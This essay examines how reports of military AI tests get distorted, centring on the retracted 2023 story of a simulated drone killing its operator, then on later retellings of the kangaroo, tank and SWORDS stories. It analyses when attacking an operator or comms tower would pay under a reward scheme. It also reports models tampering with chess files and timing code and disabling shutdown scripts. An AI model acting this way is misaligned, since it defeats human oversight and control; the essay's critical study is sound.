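Many wargamers would object that counting runs and scenarios misses the purpose of their work. They might cite Schelling's remark that people can't list what has never occurred to them. A single inventive opponent may show analysts something that 10,000 simulation runs never would, because nobody had built it into the simulation.

A single game is enough to show that something *can* happen. If the opposing team jams the drone's link just after each request, the game shows that a person can think of this tactic, and no *p*-value is needed to disprove the assumption that no opponent would. But the result should come from the players' choices, not from an umpire's invention or a random event in the rules. Someone also has to check that the tactic would work outside the game, for example by finding out whether a real jammer can detect the request in time.

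The argument doesn't apply to questions about how often something happens or why, or to games in which it doesn't happen. If one team in twenty would think of the jamming tactic, a single game has a 5 per cent chance of revealing it, and organisers need 14 games with different teams for a better than even chance. If nobody tries the tactic in a single game, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of teams that would try it is 95 per cent.

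The two approaches work best in sequence. After a team discovers the jamming tactic, engineers can add it to their simulation, vary the jammer's timing and power, and count how often the drone fires on an outdated approval.

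## The 2023 account of a drone that killed its operator

In May 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton told a conference in London about what sounded like a simulation run in which an AI-controlled drone killed its own operator to score more points. News outlets picked up the story on 1 June. By the next day, the Air Force had denied running the simulation and Hamilton had withdrawn the claim. The account therefore does not show that such a failure is possible, which a single real run could have done.

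Audiences had some reason to believe him. Hamilton was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and commanded a test group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the service tests autonomous aircraft. He had also helped develop a system that takes control of an F-16 to stop it from flying into the ground.

### From the talk to the correction

The Royal Aeronautical Society, a British professional body, held the conference on 23 and 24 May. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, by Robinson and Bridgewater, two of the society's editors, summarised talks by almost 70 speakers. It covered Hamilton's story in a few paragraphs, under a heading about whether Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, had already arrived.

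The editors described "one simulated test" in which a drone was sent to destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites and a human gave the "final go/no go". They quoted Hamilton as saying, "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat." He said the drone got points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to. In his words, "It killed the operator." He said that when the trainers took away points for killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

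The story spread after people posted extracts from the summary on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). Vice's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* ends with a log of its corrections. At 8:37 p.m. on Thursday 1 June, Vice's editors put quotation marks around "Kills" in the headline and stressed that no one had actually died. At 12:55 a.m. on 2 June, they changed the story and headline again because the Air Force had denied running the test. At 7:30 a.m., they made a third change because the Society had told them that Hamilton "misspoke".

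Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, first gave the denial to the news site Insider. A Guardian article reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI in conflict* dates the denial to Thursday evening, and Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) dates her statement to 2 June. Both dates may be right, because she gave statements to several outlets.

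On 2 June, The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) included Stefanek's denial in the text, but its headline still reported the killing. An early version of The Guardian's report put the denial at the end. Readers who saw only the headline or an extract of either report would have missed the denial.

Other outlets misattributed some of these statements. Robinson and Bridgewater had written that a test "saw" a drone do this, but Defense One wrote that Hamilton "said he saw a simulated test", which makes him an eyewitness. It also printed their sentence about the drone's "higher mission" as a quotation from him, and Vice did the same with their phrase about "highly unexpected strategies". A "higher mission" suggests a machine with purposes of its own. Hamilton is partly responsible for that impression, since Robinson and Bridgewater quote him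 directly as saying that the system "started realising" that it got its points by killing threats, which the operator sometimes told it not to do.

The BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test* attributed the word "mis-spoke" to the Air Force, but the Society had reported it after hearing from Hamilton. A record of the article's changes shows that the BBC first called his story a "virtual scenario", then about three hours later changed this to "a simulation" and added that he now called it a thought experiment. The Resource Centre's title mentions "generative AI", which produces text and images, but Hamilton had described software that learns by earning points.

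### What the statements establish and where they differ

The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A “Thought Experiment”* reproduces at length the Society's correction, which contains most of what Hamilton said afterwards. He said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment "from outside the military". He also said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". It had "never run that experiment", he said, and did not need to run it to see that this was "a plausible outcome".

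Stefanek said the Department of the Air Force "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". She added that Hamilton's comments appeared to have been "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". She did not mention a thought experiment in this statement, quoted from Insider, but she did in her statements to The War Zone, Vice and the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact.

According to both accounts, the Air Force did not run the simulation, but they differ on who made the mistake. Hamilton's explanation, that he misspoke, makes the error his own and means the summary could have quoted him accurately. The other explanation is that people who repeated his comments took them out of context. Hamilton's explanation fits the published summary better, because "We were training it in simulation" describes a real event and nothing around it indicates that the story was hypothetical.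 IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, later called the story a combination of "a misquote and a hypothetical thought experiment", but Hamilton did not say that anyone had misquoted him.

The word "anecdotal" doesn't help much either, because an anecdote is usually a story about a real event. The Society's correction also described the thought experiment as based on "plausible scenarios and likely outcomes", but a thought experiment can't show that an outcome is likely.

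The War Zone initially wondered how much the Air Force's public affairs office at headquarters would know about an obscure computer test at Eglin. This was a fair question about Stefanek's denial, but Hamilton's own denial largely answers it, because he commanded a test group there and would probably have known. However, he also had a reason to want the story to end. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn’t* considered the possibility that the government was hiding a real test, and acknowledged that there was no evidence for this.

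A real simulation would normally leave logs, a version of the software and a record of who ran it. Gizmodo pointed out that Hamilton's story never made clear what kind of simulation it was, which AI program had gone wrong or whether it belonged to a government project. No such details have emerged to support his original account. Their absence and the two denials make it very likely that the Air Force never ran the simulation he described.

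The denials concern only the Air Force, so they leave open whether a contractor, a university or another armed service had run something similar. In *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023), Full Fact stated that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, and concluded that there was no evidence for the incident as first described. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator*, rated the claim "False" for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. That verdict fits the claim that an Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation, but Full Fact's wording is better for the wider question of whether anyone's drone had done so.

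The origin of the thought experiment is also unknown. In their statements, neither Hamilton nor Stefanek named a person, paper or organisation outside the military. Vice noted a resemblance to the "paperclip maximizer", a 2003 thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told only to make paperclips removes anyone who gets in its way. Similar ideas were therefore already circulating, but the resemblance doesn't show that Hamilton took his story from Bostrom. Hamilton has since given Davies a podcast interview, in *Will AI Replace Fighter Pilots*. The listing includes a chapter called "Thought Exercise Presentation" but doesn't specify whether this means the London talk.

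### How Shanahan, Scharre and Probasco read it

A few weeks later, DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* reported several specialists' reactions. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had doubted the story from the start. He thought Hamilton meant a "BOGGSAT", military slang for a "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table", and defended him as someone who had worked seriously on responsible AI. Shanahan equated such a session with a thought experiment, but it sounds closer to a tabletop exercise, and neither involves training a drone.

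Shanahan also said that the events could not have happened as described, and that the Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons under its directive 3000.09 "would have caught anything like this". The review may be a weaker safeguard here than he suggests. It requires two senior approvals, but an early training run in a simulator could take place before either of them. A drone that really needs a human's approval for each target would probably be exempt from the review, because it would count as semi-autonomous. The directive's testing requirements would still apply, and they are more likely to reveal the problem.

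Paul Scharre of CNAS, who earlier helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, was sceptical for a more technical reason. Software trained by reinforcement learning often does surprising things. Scharre said this usually happens because the software takes directions literally or finds "hacks" in the reward system, and rarely because "some higher-level understanding" leads it to turn on its controller. He still called the scenario a good thought experiment, since he wants people in the military to anticipate what could go wrong.

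Emelia Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, immediately thought that "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". She was also dismayed that the story was losing its context and feeding science-fiction fears. After the correction, she was glad that people like Hamilton worried about the *alignment problem*, the risk that an AI system will do things its makers did not intend. Her point about testing is sound even though this test never took place, because if such behaviour is going to appear, it should appear in a simulator.

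Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that had helped revise the directive, told DefenseScoop that the thought experiment should increase confidence in the department because it showed people considering safety problems "even before a simulation". The thought experiment does show that at least one senior tester had thought about the problem, but confidence in a weapon would require evidence that its designers had addressed it.

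### When attacking the operator would pay

Scharre's explanation suggests a way to test the story without assuming that the drone resents its operator. If the software simply picks whatever earns more points, it would kill the operator only if doing so earned more points, and that depends on what the operator's decision does in the simulator.

Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes strikes on four of them. A drone that obeys earns 60 points. The operator's decision could work in any of three ways:

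- An *advisory veto* is only a message. The drone can fire anyway, so ignoring all four vetoes earns 100. Attacking the operator can't raise the score above that.
- A *blocking veto* locks the weapon for that site, but the drone may fire if it hears nothing. Killing the operator before any veto arrives earns 100, less whatever penalty the designers have set. It therefore pays whenever the penalty is below 40.
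- With *required approval*, the drone can fire only after the operator says yes. A dead operator approves nothing, so the drone earns nothing more.

The table gives the total for each choice, assuming that any attack comes before the operator's first decision and that only killing the operator carries a penalty.

| Operator's role | Obey | Try to ignore vetoes | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower |
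|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory veto | 60 | 100 | 100 − penalty | 100 |
| Blocking veto | 60 | 60 | 100 − penalty | 100 |
| Required approval | 60 | 60 | 0 − penalty | 0 |

Hamilton's story follows the blocking-veto row step by step. With no penalty, killing the operator earns 40 points more than obeying. If the designers add a penalty of 50, killing the operator earns 50, less than obeying. But destroying the tower still earns 100, because they have not penalised it. The thought experiment is coherent under this rule, and it usefully illustrates how designers can leave a bad incentive in place by penalising only the behaviour they have just seen.

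The published descriptions don't clearly match this rule, though. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the "final go/no go". South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator in simulation* stated more plainly that a human "was then supposed to sign off on any strikes". If the drone needed a "go" each time, it would have lost points by killing the person who gave it. This may be partly why IEEE Spectrum wrote that the details "really don't make a lot of sense". The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own limits, since otherwise it should have needed human input before any lethal strike.

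The difference corresponds to the Pentagon's distinction between semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons. Only the operator-supervised drone gains points when the operator falls silent.

A penalty that works in one simulation may also fail in another. If the operator vetoes 40 per cent of strikes, silencing the operator gains the drone an average of 4 points per remaining site. A penalty of 50 points outweighs that gain on a mission with 12 sites (48 points) but not on one with 13 (52 points). Engineers who trained the drone only on missions with 12 sites or fewer would see it behave well and might conclude they had solved the problem.

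Penalising the drone for destroying the tower wouldn't necessarily help either, because it could find other ways to avoid being stopped by the operator. It could fly behind a hill that blocks the radio signal, or fire before the operator has time to answer. Testers would notice a destroyed tower, but they could easily mistake a signal lost behind a hill for bad luck.

Changing what earns points works better. The designers of a simulation know which sites the operator should protect, such as those beside a hospital. If the drone loses 10 points for destroying any of those four sites, instead of earning 10, then silencing the operator and attacking everything earns it 60 − 40, or 20 points, while obeying still earns 60. But this protects only the sites the designers marked, and real operators sometimes veto a strike for reasons that nobody specified in advance.

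Engineers can also block an action instead of penalising it. The War Zone asked why the designers of the supposed test had deducted points for attacks on friendly forces instead of preventing them with geofencing, which bars the drone from operating or firing in set areas. Steve Wright, an aerospace engineer at the University of the West of England, told the BBC that designers of aircraft control computers always add a second, traditionally programmed computer that can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange. Such a safeguard could stop the drone from firing a missile at the tower, but it would need a different rule to detect that the drone was hiding from its operator's signal.

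### What else the simulator would need

Most simulators would not produce this behaviour, even with a blocking veto and no penalty, unless their designers had also built in several other features.

The operator and the tower have to exist in the simulation as objects that a weapon can destroy. A programmer training a drone to find missile sites could represent the operator with one line of code that returns "yes" six times in ten. The drone could not attack that operator, because it has no location in the simulation. The drone's permitted actions must also include firing at something other than a missile site. If the software can only choose from a list of missile sites, it can't aim at the tower, however many points it would gain.

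Killing the operator or destroying the tower then has to stop the vetoes. A simulator could show the tower in ruins while the code that generates vetoes keeps running. Badly linked models caused a similar problem in Millennium Challenge 2002, where they prevented one side's missiles from intercepting the other's. The run also has to continue after the attack, because the drone can't collect the extra points if the simulator ends the mission when the operator dies.

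Whether the attack raises the drone's score also depends on its ammunition. If the drone carries ten missiles and uses one on the tower, it can destroy only nine sites and scores 90, which is still more than the 60 it would score by obeying. But if the operator vetoed only one site in ten, obeying would also score 90, so the drone would gain nothing by attacking the tower.

Finally, the drone has to try the attack by chance during training, because reinforcement learning can't favour an action that the software has never tried. Suppose an untrained drone fires ten missiles in each run, choosing at random among 1,000 points on the map, and the tower stands at one of them. It would hit the tower about once in every 100 runs, or roughly 10,000 times in a million runs. The drone would score higher after those hits, so the software could learn to repeat them.

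Suppose that hitting the tower takes three unlikely steps in a row: turning away from the targets, flying back to base and aiming at a friendly building. If the drone takes each step by chance once in 1,000 times, it will complete all three about once in a billion attempts. The drone would probably never discover the attack during training, even though the attack would raise its score. It might also learn early on to fly towards missile sites, and would then try other directions less often.

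A drone could learn to attack its operator through reinforcement learning without understanding what an operator is, because its software needs only a record of which actions preceded higher scores. Hamilton's phrase "started realising" is therefore misleading, though the behaviour would be just as dangerous.

Other kinds of software might not need to discover this tactic by accident. A program that plans ahead by comparing actions in a model of the world could calculate that destroying the tower would stop the vetoes, if its model included that connection. A language model's training text may describe people cutting communication lines and disabling alarms, so the model could propose the attack without having tried it. The BBC reported a suggestion on social media that any such test would more likely have followed a planned scenario. In that case someone would have written the attack into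 the script, and the result would be no evidence of what a drone might learn.

### Documented cases of specification gaming

Researchers use the term *specification gaming* for cases where a system scores well by satisfying the letter of its scoring rule but not its purpose. Scharre described to DefenseScoop a reinforcement-learning bot that was bad at Tetris and learned to pause the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost. The best-known program to do this, which the computer scientist Tom Murphy presented in 2013, instead searched for button presses that would raise certain numbers in the game's memory, and pausing kept those numbers from falling. Software can therefore exploit a flawed goal by searching ahead, without any training on rewards.

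Reinforcement learning has produced similar results. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes software trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat stopped racing and circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet on average scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

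The head-on attacks in DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials are a borderline case. The agents exploited a simulator in which they apparently lost nothing by risking a collision, but the organisers had permitted such attacks and wanted the agents to shoot down their opponents. These examples all support Hamilton's general point that software can find strategies its makers did not expect. But neither Tetris nor the boat race had a supervisor who could stop the program, so they provide no direct evidence that software would attack a supervisor.

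More recent cases involving language models resemble the drone story more closely. Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues, in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), told models to beat a strong chess program. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often tried to tamper with the game instead of playing it, for example by altering the file that recorded the positions of the pieces. Earlier models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

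The researchers had built that experiment to see whether models would cheat, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found similar behaviour in its ordinary tests (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to make programs run faster, the model sometimes interfered with the code that measured their speed. The drone in the account does roughly the same thing when it destroys the tower to prevent a veto.

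The closest parallel is *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. They gave models simple tasks on a computer and warned them that a script would shut the computer down before they had finished. Several models sometimes disabled the script so that they could carry on, even when instructed not to interfere. In some versions of the experiment, a model did this in up to 97 per cent of runs.

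Researchers disagree about why the models resist shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who examined an earlier version of the experiment, argued that the instructions to finish the tasks and to allow the shutdown conflicted. The models they tested stopped resisting once the instructions stated that the shutdown took priority. Schlatter and colleagues also tried clearer instructions, but some models still resisted. If ambiguous instructions are the main cause, the experiment resembles Hamilton's drone scenario more closely in one respect, because the drone's designers had also failed to make obeying the operator worth more than finishing the mission.

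These experiments show that software can disable a shutdown mechanism when doing so helps it complete a task. They are weaker evidence about killing an operator. The models disabled a script that they could see and had the access to change. They were also following written instructions, whereas Hamilton's drone was learning from points in a simulator. The 97 per cent figure comes from a set-up that researchers designed to study this behaviour, so it can't be used as an estimate for a military drone.

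Hamilton's claim that the scenario is plausible therefore holds for a drone whose designers let it fire unless told not to, reward it for every site destroyed and give its software a way to cut the link to the operator. If the drone needs approval for each shot, the claim holds only if the software can forge that approval. A program that can rewrite a chess position might be able to do so on a poorly protected computer, so engineers would need to protect the approval messages as well as the person who sends them.

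He was also right that nobody needs an experiment to notice the incentive, since a few lines of arithmetic are enough. But the arithmetic can't show how often drones would learn the attack during training. Researchers could measure this in a simple simulator with no real weapons or military data. They could train the same software with an advisory veto, a blocking veto and required approval, repeat the training for each version from many random starting points, and count how many of the trained drones attack the operator or the tower.

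## Other test stories that changed in the retelling

Hamilton withdrew his drone story about a day after it spread. Other stories about military tests and machines have circulated for years, and most began with a real event. Retellers then turned a programming mistake into a lesson, described a mechanical fault as the machine rebelling, or left out the conditions that explained a result. The earliest traceable version usually shows where the story changed.

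### A programming mistake becomes a lesson

John English's *Code reuse* (1999), posted to an online programming group that December, passed on a story about armed kangaroos. In the story, Australian military programmers wanted kangaroos in a helicopter simulator because a startled herd can give away a helicopter's position. To save work, they reused the code for infantry soldiers and changed the picture. When pilots flew low over the herd to impress some American visitors, the kangaroos hopped behind a hill and fired a barrage of Stinger anti-aircraft missiles.

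The story came from Anne-Marie Grisogono, who headed the land simulation division of Australia's defence research organisation and had told it at a science festival in Canberra on 6 May. *Australian virtual reality kanga-rues the day* reprints her own account, which is less dramatic and odder. Her programmers added wildlife "for a bit of extra fun". They started with a simulated Stinger team because it could already detect an approaching helicopter, then set it to retreat on contact and gave it the image of a kangaroo. They forgot to remove its weapons and its instruction to fire. They found the mistake the first time they tried it in the laboratory, with no visitors present. Since nobody had chosen a type of projectile, the kangaroos fired the simulator's default object, a large multicoloured beachball.

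Grisogono had left the beachballs out of her talk, which may explain the missiles in the retelling. A listener who hears that a Stinger team kept its weapons will naturally assume that it fired Stingers. The omission does not explain where the Americans or the kangaroos' tactical purpose came from. English's version also has a moral about object-oriented programming, in which new software objects inherit the properties of old ones. Ted Dennison, who had worked on simulators for about five years, replied the next day that the incident had almost nothing to do with inheritance. He said that simulator engineers often display one kind of unit as another, and that he had once watched three piles of rubble fly in formation for half an hour.

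The correction was already online when English posted the story. The Risks Digest (1999), an online forum about computer failures, had published the story by July and Grisogono's version by the end of January 2000. Snopes, a site that checks rumours, still rates the story "True" in *Shoot Me Kangaroo Down, Sport*. It explains below the rating that only the gist is true, but a reader who sees only the rating will believe that the details about missiles and Americans are true too.

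### A question becomes an event

Lecturers have long told students a story about an army that trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted its test photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on a new set. The photographs of tanks showed one kind of weather and those of empty woods showed another, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

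Nobody has found a record of this test. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects dozens of tellings, traces the published ones back to 1991 and 1992 and to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticizing AI. In a 1992 paper with Stuart Dreyfus, he introduced the story as "the legend of" an early application. In a book from the same year, he told it in nearly the same words without calling it a legend, as Jeff Kaufman noticed in *Detecting Tanks* (2015). Neither the 1992 paper nor the book cites a source.

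The story's details also vary. In Dreyfus's version the tanks stood in sunshine, but by 1998 another writer had put them under cloud. In later versions the network learned the angle of the shadows, or the way a laboratory had developed the film. Some tellers set the story in the 1960s and others in the 1980s. In a Rice University lecture from 2002, the network no longer classifies photographs but controls unmanned tanks in the 1991 Gulf War, which on hazy days would "start firing like crazy".

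*Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes real research of this kind at the electronics company Philco, using a two-level statistical classifier to find targets in aerial photographs. In 1991 Kanal recalled that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report on the project describes a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the pictures, which would have made it hard for the classifier to rely on sunshine. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* suggests that the story began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about this sort of work at a conference in the 1960s. If so, Fredkin asked what would happen if the network had learned the wrong thing, and later tellers reported that it had.

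This is a reconstruction, and the classified reports could in principle describe a failure that Kanal left out. Kaufman argued that a real participant would have come forward by now. Secrecy weakens that argument, although Kanal did come forward and described a success.

One popular version from 1998 includes the caveat that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrates a real problem. The problem is real, but testers can't learn from an invented case how often it happens or whether ordinary checks would catch it. Using a real laboratory example instead also requires care. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would spot the flaw. Within a year, a writer was describing the flaw as an accident.

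### A fault becomes a rebellion

SWORDS was an armed ground robot that a soldier operated by remote control. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. At a robotics conference in Pittsburgh in April 2008, someone asked Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground combat systems, what had become of them. National Defense reported that he said the turret had moved without a command and that, although the gun had never fired on its own, "everybody lost confidence in it".

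Popular Mechanics covered the same session. *Is it really an issue of "being taken out of context?"*, a post on the blog opswarfare (2008), reprints the magazine's paragraph, which describes Fahey's answer as vague and adds that the Army had pulled the robots off the battlefield almost at once. Fahey's most quoted words, "the gun started moving when it was not intended to move", don't say which way it moved or place the incident in Iraq.

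Other outlets added claims about where the gun had pointed. The Register's *US war robots in Iraq 'turned guns' on fleshy comrades* (2008) reported that the robot had apparently tried to aim at American soldiers. Gizmodo's *Combat Robot Attempts Rebellion Against Human Masters in Iraq* guessed that the gun had pointed somewhere it shouldn't, "like at friendlies". Its text also says the incident might have set the programme back 10 to 20 years, but the headline says the Army decided to halt it for that long. Both pieces were partly joking, but the joke depends on a robot that can choose a target, and a human operator did that for SWORDS. An uncommanded movement in a remote-controlled machine suggests a fault in the controls, the radio link or the motor.

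The correction then went too far in the other direction. The manufacturer, Foster-Miller, and the Army's programme manager said that the robots had never left Iraq, according to *Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded* (2008), a post from Wired's military blog. In Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq*, the manufacturer calls the whole affair "an urban legend". But evidence that the robots were still in Iraq refutes only the claim that they were withdrawn. The claim that a gun moved came from a named official speaking in public, whom two publications quoted in similar terms. Popular Mechanics pressed the companies for details and concluded, in an update quoted in Slashdot's *The Inside Story of the Armed Robot Pullout Rumor*, that the nature of the "technical issues" remained a mystery. Nobody has published how many times a gun moved, or on how many robots.

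### A rate loses its conditions

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* is the earliest account. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the second task, yet "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

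So the program's 25 per cent score came from data unlike anything it had learned from. The Military Times later wrote that the program scored roughly 25 per cent "in real conditions", in an article about drones and who makes the final decision to strike. That changes the meaning, because Simpson had described a switch of sensor and angle, and a real mission might have used the original ones. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* kept the two angles but changed the missile to a surface-to-air one. Fudzilla credited Simpson with a definition of "brittle" AI that Defense One had taken from the researcher Missy Cummings.

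Even the original account doesn't say how many images were tested. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the program's accuracy would be 3 to 65 per cent if it got 2 of 8 images right, but 22 to 28 per cent if it got 200 of 800 right. Accuracy is also hard to interpret when an image may contain several missiles, because a program could find three out of four and still get the image wrong. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed between the two tasks, so the result can't show which of them lowered the accuracy.

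The 90 per cent figure is ambiguous. Simpson may have meant that the program's average confidence score was 90 per cent, or that it gave high scores to nine answers in ten and low scores to the rest. In the second case, an operator could at least set the low-scoring answers aside. Slashdot's headline, *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*, doesn't quite match either reading, because a program like this scores each answer and normally doesn't assess its overall success. Simpson is still right that a program that fails while reporting high confidence is more dangerous than one that fails while reporting low confidence. His account is decent evidence that the Air Force had such a program, but poor evidence of how well military target recognition worked in 2021, let alone now.

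### Why the accounts change

Secrecy causes some of the distortion because it hides the details outsiders would need to correct a story. The Army classified Kanal's reports, so for thirty years people could say anything about tanks and photographs. Officials who may discuss a test only in general terms also tend to give one memorable figure without describing the method.

The stories change further in talks. A speaker with twenty minutes keeps the kangaroos and leaves out the beachballs, and an official answering an audience question doesn't give the robots' serial numbers. Listeners fill the gaps with whatever seems likely, so a story can change without anyone intending to mislead.

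People who retell a test usually want to warn or to promote, and the two groups leave out different things. Someone warning about brittle AI tends to leave out the change of sensor, because the warning sounds stronger without it. Promoters prefer to leave out what the machine still can't do, as the Army did in its publicity for Project Convergence when it announced, before the evaluators had finished, that a network was ready. Speed figures are especially convenient for promoters. In 2025 Breaking Defense reported a general's account of an Air Force planning experiment in which human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in "roughly eight seconds". That makes the AI 400 times as fast per plan, but the figure leaves out the time needed to check that the plans work. If an officer needs ten minutes to check each one, checking the AI's ten plans takes 100 minutes,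 while the human staff's three can be produced and checked in about 46.

Headline writers then have to fit what is left of the story into a dozen words. An accurate headline for SWORDS would have been "Gun moved without a command, cause unknown", but few people would have shared it.

### Seven questions for any account

A reader can undo much of this by asking these questions in order. The second column gives the safest assumption if there is no answer.

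| Question | If nobody can answer it |
|---|---|
| Was anything run? | Treat the account as a thought experiment |
| On what? | Don't extend a result about one component to a whole weapon |
| By whom? | Assume that nobody is in a position to correct the details |
| What was the machine allowed to do? | Don't read a choice or a motive into its behaviour |
| How many runs, and under what conditions? | Conclude at most that the behaviour can happen |
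| Where is the record? | Treat numbers and quotations as somebody's recollection |
| Who has confirmed it? | Count all the retellings as one source |

People probably neglect the last question most. Twenty articles about the same remark look like twenty pieces of evidence, but they share one source. Reports of the 95 per cent figure from Payne's nuclear tournament, for example, all go back to one paper and its press release.

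### The Marines and the cardboard box

In a well-known story from *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a group of Marines who spent six days walking around in front of a robot so that DARPA's engineers could train it to detect people. On the seventh day the engineers parked it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged the Marines to reach and touch it undetected. Two of them somersaulted for 300 metres, and two hid under a cardboard box, giggling. One stripped a fir tree and walked along behind the branches. "Eight Marines — not a single one got detected", said Phil Root, the DARPA official who told Scharre the story.

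The experiment almost certainly took place. Root described it as something he had set up himself, and a DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023) that the passage appeared to refer to an experiment in the agency's Squad X programme. This makes the story better supported than the one about Hamilton's drone.

The spokesperson described "an early prototype test" of a way to warn infantry squads that people were approaching, but news reports described the system differently. Task & Purpose called it a security camera in its headline, *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Business Insider's opening sentence described it as "state-of-the-art robots used by the Pentagon", and Futurism contrasted the cardboard box with "billions of taxpayer dollars", a sum that covers far more than one prototype.

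A DARPA team ran the test, with Marines as both trainers and opponents. In 2019 DARPA identified Phil Root as the manager of Squad X, so he was in a position to know what happened. Many readers never learned that he was the source. The story spread widely a month before the book came out, when an editor at The Economist posted pages from the book on Twitter, and HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* attributed the anecdotes to "an unknown source named 'Phil'".

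The machine could only detect people. Business Insider wrote that the robots could "identify human targets", which suggests a weapon, but Root had told The Verge in 2019 that the Squad X systems then under test did not involve weapons. When the detector missed a Marine in the traffic circle, the Marine won a game. If the same detector had controlled a gun, mistaking a fir tree for a person might have been more worrying than missing someone.

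Eight Marines tried to avoid detection and all succeeded, but press accounts describe the methods of only five. If the eight attempts were independent, zero detections would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to 31 per cent for tricks like these. But two Marines shared a box and two somersaulted, possibly side by side, so the attempts weren't fully independent. Counting each pair as one attempt leaves at most six and raises the limit to 39 per cent.

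A more serious gap is that neither Task & Purpose nor Business Insider gives the share of normally walking people that the robot detected that day. Scharre's explanation is that engineers had trained it on people walking, so it had not learned to recognize people somersaulting or hiding under boxes. This is plausible and fits what is known about such software. But if the robot would also have missed half of the people walking normally, part of the explanation is that it detected people poorly in general. The testers could have settled the matter in an afternoon by having a few Marines walk in upright at random moments between the others.

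The only public account of the test is Root's recollection, as Scharre quotes it. No log, video or test report appears to be available, and Business Insider could not establish when the test took place. Some details may have become exaggerated over time, such as the 300 metres of somersaults, which would take 200 rolls at a metre and a half each.

DARPA has confirmed part of the story. Its spokesperson confirmed the purpose of the experiment and the early state of the prototype, but had not read the book and did not mention the box, the tree or the number eight. The agency added that in the next experiment the team's detection ability "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". That claim needs the same scrutiny, because DARPA gave no number of runs or detection rate and didn't say whether anyone in the second experiment tried a box.

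It is reasonable, then, to believe that some Marines once got past an early detector by walking and rolling, giggling as they went, and that people who know how a detector was trained can find ways around it within a day. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023.
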